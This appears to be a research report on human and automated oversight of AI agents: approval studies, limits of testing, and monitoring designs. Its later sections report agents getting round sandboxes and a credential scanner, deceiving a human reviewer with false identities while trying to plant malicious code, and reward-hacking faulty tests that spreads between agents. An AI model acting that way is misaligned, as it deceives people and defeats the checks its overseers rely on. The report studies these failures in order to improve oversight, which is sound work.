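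Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one racial group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. When the AI's bias was milder, the researchers found no significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's recommendations.

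Some of this deference may have been reasonable, since a recommendation can serve as a tie-breaker when four candidates are equally good and there is about a minute to read each résumé. But in some conditions, even participants who rated the AI's advice as poor shifted towards the candidates it favoured. The researchers excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

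A reviewer may be unable to recognise this kind of error from one case. Each shortlist is defensible because everyone on it is qualified, and the discrimination becomes clear only across many shortlists. An employer can look for it by comparing selection rates between groups, without relying on recruiters to notice it.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. These participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the usual stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the test is not yet a proven remedy.

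### One dangerous command in a coding session

The catch rate of 13.6% used earlier comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which can ask the user to approve each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

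Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 14%. Anthropic's automated classifier, which checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

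| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so asking people like these to review everything a monitor lets through would add very little protection. They might do better with commands that a monitor has already flagged, because a warning gives them a reason to look closely, but the experiment did not test that.

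### How far the coding result applies

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about, and some may have assumed this. They also knew they were being evaluated. Engineers working on their own company's servers have more reason to read each command and may know which folders matter. They may therefore catch more than 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands, but even at three times that rate, they would miss more than half.

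The choice of commands also favoured the classifier, whose purpose is to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The command that deleted the sales exports was harmful because an accountant would need those files. Nothing in its text indicated that, so the 89% catch rate is not evidence that the classifier would have stopped it. The engineer might have stopped it, but only if they knew or found out what was in the folder.

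Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default for many customers. The company chose the commands and the comparison, though that does not make the counts wrong. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. A program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053.

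The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people at different points in their sessions. If testers who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to have passed 50 requests when the command appeared, part of the fall is due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Data from real use, where people were doing their own work, partly addresses the objection about ownership. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, users had chosen how to run the agent, so differences between users or tasks could explain some of the gap. Another limitation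 is that a model graded the harm.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that routine human approval of commands should not be the main protection against obvious dangers. It does not show that human review is useless for unusual or high-stakes actions, and Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Plans and single commands

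Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Rejection rates don't measure how often users catch errors. Most commands are harmless, so users could approve 97% of them without being careless, and they may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. Still, the difference between the rejection rates for commands and plans suggests that people read plans and form opinions about them, which fits the testers' poor results with single commands.

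According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), abstract plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, but most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the agent acted under automatic approval, so nobody was asked to review the action and catch the error. In 31, the request did not reveal what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports had both problems. Automatic approval is common. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and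 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

Approving a plan works only if the plan is specific and the agent keeps to it. The engineer would have had a reason to ask the accounts department about a plan to "delete sales exports more than two years old", but not about a plan to "remove unused files".

### Fuller requests

A request can also show how an action relates to what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a request that shows only this step looks harmless.

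Eighty volunteers each used one of four designs to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The catch rates and false alarm rates below are calculated from the study's reported approvals.

| What the request showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
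| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the action's effect may have helped further, but the uncertain estimate was also consistent with no difference from the plain log. Neither design worked especially well when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each design.

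False alarms matter when harmful actions are rare. If, as in the earlier example, one action in 1,000 is harmful and each wrongly blocked action costs $500, replacing the short description with the best design pays for itself only if a harmful action would cost more than about $95,000, even without counting the reviewer's extra time. Fuller requests therefore make most sense for a short list of high-stakes actions. In practice, reviewers might both catch fewer harmful actions and raise fewer false alarms, because people who see an unsafe request every other time are likely to be more suspicious than people who see one in 1,000.

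More information can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking long records of agents' work and found that it increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. An organisation therefore can't judge its oversight by how busy or confident its reviewers are.

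### Fewer requests

Fewer requests should leave more time for each, but do not by themselves improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

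People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Another group first set standing rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions in this group.

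People chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so the rules rarely settled anything in advance. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan could not isolate the reason for the difference, and the comparison is less certain because Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

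The experiment is good evidence that fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. But it reduced requests only from 18 to 11, compared with 300 to six in the storage-server example, and the participants weren't choosing which few decisions deserved two minutes each. An organisation that cuts requests needs to use the time it saves on better reviews. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a related comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them.

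### Judging first and making checks easier

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experimental research in which having reviewers judge a case before they saw the machine's answer reduced over-reliance on AI. This approach suits decisions such as loan applications, where a reviewer can reach an independent view from the file. It's harder to apply to a command in the middle of an agent's work, because the reviewer may not know what the alternatives were.

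Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

Reviewers also need an easy way to correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. A benefits clerk who must write a report after each override faces the same kind of extra effort.

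### Planted errors

Practice alone may not teach reviewers when to distrust a system. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It calls for randomised trials of human oversight before organisations use high-risk AI, and says they should not use a system in its current form if a trial shows that reviewers can't prevent its biases.

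After deployment, an organisation can keep testing reviewers by planting errors among real requests, as Anthropic did once in each session. Telling reviewers afterwards which planted errors they missed would provide some of the feedback that the hiring and banking professionals lacked. This would plausibly make reviewers more alert, but none of these experiments measured whether it does.

Planted errors also increase the share of harmful requests that reviewers see. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Adding two planted errors a day would provide 50 tests in 25 working days, but the reviewer would see about 11 times as many harmful requests as before. If that makes them more careful, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate without planted errors, so the organisation should keep planting them for as long as it relies on the result.

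## What novel agent behaviour is and why testing misses it

The tests that developers run before releasing an agent, like planted errors, cover only failures that somebody has thought of. Novel behaviour is any kind of behaviour that the designers did not anticipate in their tests or rules. Some of it is harmless, such as when an agent starts writing its notes in Portuguese. The harmful kinds are hard to oversee because they aren't on the list of actions that need approval and no reviewer has practised recognising them.

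Whether something is novel depends on what people already expect. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, uses a definition from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Under that definition, a situation is novel if it violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in an AI system's model of the world. *AI Autonomy* (2022) adds that an object can be novel to one agent and familiar to another. For oversight, the relevant assumptions are those of the people who test and supervise the agent. A trick may be novel to a developer who never thought to test for it, even if the model's training data contains many accounts of it.

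### Three kinds of novelty

An agent can meet an unfamiliar situation, respond to a familiar situation in an unfamiliar way, or take ordinary actions that have an unfamiliar consequence.

Suppose a country replaces its currency in the middle of a month, and a payroll agent has to pay half of each salary in the old currency and half in the new one. The agent may apply its usual rules, but nobody has checked what those rules do in this unfamiliar situation.

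OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", a behaviour that was particularly common in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The behaviour was new, although people had been asking chatbots to do sums for years.

Ordinary actions can have unfamiliar consequences. Suppose 500 companies use the same purchasing agent, which orders a little early whenever a supplier's stock is falling. Each order is sensible and within the agent's spending limit. But each order also lowers the stock, which prompts the other agents to order too, and the supplier sells out in an hour although no company needs more than usual. Someone who read one agent's record would find nothing wrong.

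A developer would need different tests to discover these problems. Running a new model on old requests can reveal an unfamiliar response, but not the effects of a currency change that hasn't happened yet. Testing a single purchasing agent can't reveal a rush among 500 of them.

### Rare failures and gradual change

Rare failures are not necessarily novel. *NovelCraft* (2022), a dataset based on the video game Minecraft, distinguishes a novelty, which shows that a system's model of the world needs revising, from an outlier, a rare event that the model already allows for. A company can apply the same distinction to its list of possible failures. If a payroll agent pays the wrong account once in 100,000 transfers, that failure is already on the list, and the company at most needs to correct its estimate of how often it happens. If the agent opens a new bank account to get around a transfer limit,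 the company has to add a new type of failure to the list.

By this standard, deleting the sales exports was not novel. People have long deleted files that someone else still needed, and they make backups for that reason. The company just had no rule covering that folder.

Whether a behaviour counts as novel depends on how broadly the company describes each kind of failure. The description "The agent does something its user would not want" covers every failure, so none would ever be novel. A useful description is specific enough for somebody to write a test or a rule from it.

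A gradual change in use can raise an agent's error rate even if the agent does nothing new. Suppose a company's agent misreads 1% of typed invoices and 10% of handwritten ones. If the share of handwritten invoices rises from 1% to 30% over a year, the overall error rate more than triples, from about 1.1% to 3.7%, though no single day looks unusual. The company could predict this increase from its existing tests by tracking the share of handwritten invoices.

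### A familiar event everywhere at once

An airline's agent rebooks passengers after a cancellation, and its developer has tested it on thousands of cancelled flights, one at a time. Then a storm closes an airport and the airline cancels 400 flights in a morning, leaving 60,000 passengers to compete for 5,000 free seats.

The situation as a whole is unfamiliar, even though each cancellation is familiar. *AI Autonomy* calls this contextual novelty, meaning something known appears in an unexpected context. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) has a separate category for changes in the environment that may affect every task at once. Waymo's driverless taxis encountered such a change in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco.

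The storm can also produce an unfamiliar consequence. The agent might hold a seat for each passenger while it waits for a reply. This is harmless when one flight is cancelled, but in the storm, seats held for 5,000 people who are asleep or have already gone home can block everyone else. If the airline had tested the agent on a storm like this, the event would still be rare, but the airline would know how the agent behaves in it.

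### More sequences than anyone can test

An agent that chooses between 10 commands at each step can go through 20 steps in 10^20 different ways. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years. The agent on the storage server took 300 actions, so testing every possible sequence of that length would take far longer.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this follows from agents' purpose of working flexibly without step-by-step instructions. They add that testing many steps costs much more than testing a single reply, so most organisations that use agents can't afford reliable coverage.

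Most differences between sequences don't matter. An agent that lists folders by name is doing much the same as one that lists them by size. When testers know which differences matter, they can sort the sequences into groups and try a few from each instead of trying them all, and this works well, as it does for engineers testing ordinary software. But a novel failure often depends on a difference that nobody thought important, so the harmful sequences end up in a group of mostly harmless ones, and the testers may never try a harmful one.

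### Tests that don't resemble real use

Even a sequence the testers do try may turn out differently in use. OpenAI says traditional tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave because they don't cover every kind of misbehaviour, their designers choose prompts with known problems in mind, and models can often distinguish tests from real use. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify records as tests or real use, the model labelled almost 100% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations.

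A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it expects no real consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. That finding doesn't cover cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

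OpenAI has responded by building tests from recent real conversations. It removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests. The method's estimates of how often each type of misbehaviour would occur after release were off by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI also found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

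This is good evidence that realistic tests can reveal unfamiliar responses. They are less useful for unfamiliar situations, because they reuse old conversations, which can't include events that haven't happened. They also reveal little about consequences that build up over weeks or between agents, since OpenAI mostly simulates one reply at a time. In its experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages.

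### The rule of three

A perfectly realistic test can still miss a rare failure because there are too few runs. If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests and credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

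The table shows what a clean record allows for an agent that people run a million times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on failures is still about 300 a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need three million clean tests. If each took three hours, 1,000 copies of the agent working around the clock would need just over a year, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

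Kaur warns against concluding that safety tests are worthless. About 300 clean tests are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence. But 520 clean tests can hardly distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 runs from one that fails once in 2,000, because the worse model is 77% as likely as the better one to pass them all.

Skilled testing can reveal more than a larger number of routine tests. In one of Kaur's examples, a tester can provoke harmful behaviour from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, but the tester has to know which behaviour to look for.

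Developers can also extrapolate from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each of a set of queries was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model hadn't yet given one. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. When the paper used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method helps with rare but known failures, but not with novel ones, because developers have to specify the harmful behaviour first and assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source.

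### When the rule is too optimistic

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent, and that somebody would notice a failure. Agents often break all three assumptions.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's real runs are unlike anything in its tests. The rule sets no limit on how often those runs fail. If s is their share, the highest plausible failure rate overall is

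(1 − s) × 3/n + s

With 10,000 clean tests and a million runs a day, this allows about 10,300 failures a day instead of 300. With a million clean tests it still allows about 10,000, because more tests of the same kind still don't cover the unfamiliar runs. Probably only some of those runs would fail, but if only 5% of them did, there would be 500 extra failures a day. Where tests are deliberately harder than real use, the rule may overestimate failures in the situations they cover.

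*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 tasks with 100 attempts each, and every attempt at a task turns out the same way, the developer has only 100 independent tests. The limit on the failure rate is then 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

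The value of a clean record also depends on how well the testers can detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a finding of no harm. If an agent's testers notice only half of its failures, the limit doubles to 600 a day. If they check only for known kinds of failure, a clean record sets no limit on how often new kinds occur.

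Persistent agents create a further problem because they can try again after failing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent in testing fails all ten of its attempts at each stage. These results show with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task in use is at most 1%, but only up to a certain number of attempts. That limit is at least 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

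Average rates can also hide a common cause. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting through each of two security checks. If the checks fail independently, it gets through both 0.01% of the time. But if it gets through only on the 1% of days when the whole security system is down, it gets through both 1% of the time, or 100 times as often.

### An OpenAI model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes failures that led the company to pause its own staff's access to a new model. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent from affecting anything outside it, but this model often kept looking for a way around those limits.

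In one case, a model working on a public benchmark had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to look for other systems' private solutions. The model disguised the credential to get past the scanner and told the user it had done so.

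A blocked route is a familiar situation, so the novelty was in the model's response. If testers had stopped each run after 30 minutes, they would have missed that response and recorded no escape on the benchmark task.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that examines a whole run rather than single actions. When it recreated a few of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the catch rate, so outsiders can't apply the rule of three. The recreated incidents also tested the safeguards only against kinds of failure OpenAI had already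 seen.

The blogger thezvi argues that these failures were not really unexpected, and that OpenAI doesn't explain how it will catch new behaviours it hasn't anticipated. People had predicted that a capable system would try to get round restrictions to finish its task, but that general prediction had not led to a test that caught this behaviour, so it was still novel to the people overseeing the model. The criticism about future behaviours is stronger. OpenAI's best answer is that it found the problem by giving a few people access and watching closely. This method can catch failures nobody predicted, but only if someone recognises them.

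### Unsanctioned actions in a security test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

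AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks, so the result doesn't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. Nine of the 10 runs with incidents were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no such incidents in 44 runs, but their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%. Most of the 19 actions were part of one line of activity by a single agent, so they shouldn't count as 19 separate failures.

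The agents did this partly because the challenges were hard, a mistake in some of the prompts led them to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. AISI can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so a belief that they were in a test may also have contributed.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data traffic on July 28, about three days after the behaviour began. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents' actions in real time. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

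In *Incident Report*, the software developer Willison (2026) found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. AISI partly concedes this, saying that it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An outsider could have predicted the behaviour, but AISI had no rule or test for it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents built by leading companies acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many runs went well.

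### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent in AISI's test left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of influence between agents, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions were not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report any task that the agent couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

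Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat in a team.

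Part of the effect came from how the team's instructions described the task. A sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a team whose instructions omitted that sentence and whose file was empty. Few testers would expect such an ordinary sentence to have so large an effect.

A reviewer can catch almost every cheat and still leave examples for other agents to copy. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared file still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

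Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other 191, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the 191 that cheated rose over three rounds from 11% to 30%, or about 57 agents. At the 2% rate, about four would have cheated.

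The evidence that agents carry the habit to new work is weaker. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work. Most of the agents also ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. With only 84 cases, its true rate of cheating in that situation could still be as high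 as about 3.5%. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

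## How continuous monitoring works

Continuous monitoring can reveal behaviour that no test covered, if the behaviour leaves a record and something in the record raises an alarm. Tests of single agents gave little sign of the cheating that Vaid found in teams, but someone watching the teams work could have seen it spread.

### Testing, validation and audit

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Before release, the developer runs the agent on 500 old invoices, which is testing. The finance director approves every payment above $50,000, which is human validation. Each March, outside accountants check a sample of the past year's payments against written standards, which is an audit.

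In June, fraudsters posing as the suppliers start emailing the agent new bank details, and the agent accepts them. The old invoices included no such emails, the payments are too small to reach the director, and the accountants won't arrive for nine months. A monitor that reads each payment record as the agent creates it could flag the new account numbers the same day.

Definitions of monitoring and auditing vary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any kind of measurement as monitoring once a system is in at least partial use. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes a narrower practice, in which automated systems track an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or escalate to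 a person. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training, and uses "adversarial auditing" to mean stress tests rather than periodic inspections. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its longer report, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

Monitoring can be continuous without covering every action. Suppose a bank reads a random 1% of its agent's sessions every night. If a harmful action occurs in one session, the bank has a 1% chance of reading that session. If the same fault occurs in 300 sessions, the chance of reading at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for finding repeated errors, such as a misread refund policy, but will probably miss a single disastrous payment.

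### From a record to a new rule

Monitoring starts with recording. The scaffold saves the user's request, each command, its result, the time, and the account the agent used. Some developers also save the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Any gap in the record limits every later step. If the record includes 95% of harmful actions and the monitor flags 80% of those, it flags only 76% of the total. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the record or switch off the recording.

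Automated screening then picks out the parts of the record that need attention. A fixed rule takes little compute and works well for anything somebody can describe exactly, such as a payment to a new account. A language model can compare an action with what the user asked for, a comparison that is hard to write as a rule. Other monitors score how unusual the behaviour is, or prompt a model with an open-ended question about it.

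The alerts need grouping and ranking before anyone reads them. If one faulty script sets off the same alert 200 times, a reviewer should see it once, with a count. Alerts about an agent that is still running usually belong near the top of the queue, because a quick response can limit the damage. An incident that ended last week may be less urgent, even if it caused a bigger loss.

A person then judges whether the alert is correct and how much harm has been done. For the folder of sales exports, the reviewer would need the engineer's request and a list of the files, and might have to call the accounts department. Recording the reason for the decision as well as the decision helps whoever later improves the monitor.

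The response depends on what has already happened. Blocking cancels one action and lets the agent carry on. Pausing stops the agent while someone investigates, but may leave a job half done. Rolling back restores an earlier state, but only if the action is reversible. If the agent has published a password, someone also has to change it. A quick response can't make up for slow detection. AISI stopped its test runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for about three days.

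Finally, the organisation turns what it has learned into a rule or a test. After losing the exports, the retail company could require approval for any deletion of more than 50 gigabytes. It should first run the rule on a month of old records. If the rule would have held back 900 harmless deletions, it needs to be narrower. The company could also test the next version of the agent on a copy of a server that contains old but important files, which might prevent the mistake instead of only catching it.

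### What each check can still prevent

An organisation can screen an action before it runs, watch a session while it is under way, or read the record afterwards.

| When the check happens | What it can use | What it can still prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The request and earlier actions | The action itself | The agent has to wait |
| During a session | Actions and results so far | Later actions in the session | Some harm has already happened |
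| After a session | The full record and other sessions | Repeats, and lasting loss if the action is reversible | The harm continues until someone finds it |

In the case of the agent that made eleven payments of $4,600, a check that compares each payment with the $5,000 limit lets them all through. A monitor that adds up the session's payments every few minutes might pause the agent after the third payment, at $13,800, and stop the remaining $36,800 from going out. An overnight review would find all eleven payments, but only after the money had gone, and the company would have to ask for the $50,600 back.

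The best option here is to add each payment to the running total before it goes out. The second payment would push the total over the limit, so only $4,600 would leave the account. The timing of a check is therefore a separate choice from how much of the record it uses. A check before an action can use everything that has happened so far, but not the action's result or anything later.

Making an agent wait for a check before each action often adds little delay. If each check takes two seconds, the storage-server agent's 300 actions add ten minutes to a three-hour job. But thorough checks that take a minute each would add five hours, so slow checks are more practical if they run alongside the session or after it, or if they cover only a few actions.

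Partnership on AI recommends combining checks before actions, during execution and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure. It suggests stronger detection where the stakes are high, an action is hard to reverse, or the agent has more freedom, such as a memory that lasts between sessions or a free choice of tools.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor, a classifier that screens Claude Code's actions before they run. Some actions skip this check, such as reading files or editing them inside the current project, where the user can review the changes. The classifier checks most other actions, including running operating-system commands, sending requests to websites and creating further agents.

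The classifier is itself a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the action goes ahead. If the answer is yes, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

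Both stages use the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to mark a dangerous command as safe. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because these may contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans that content before it reaches the agent and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

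Anthropic tested other designs. The classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it was also given the explanations and contents. When it was given only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for example, by disabling logs), trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to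 somebody else.

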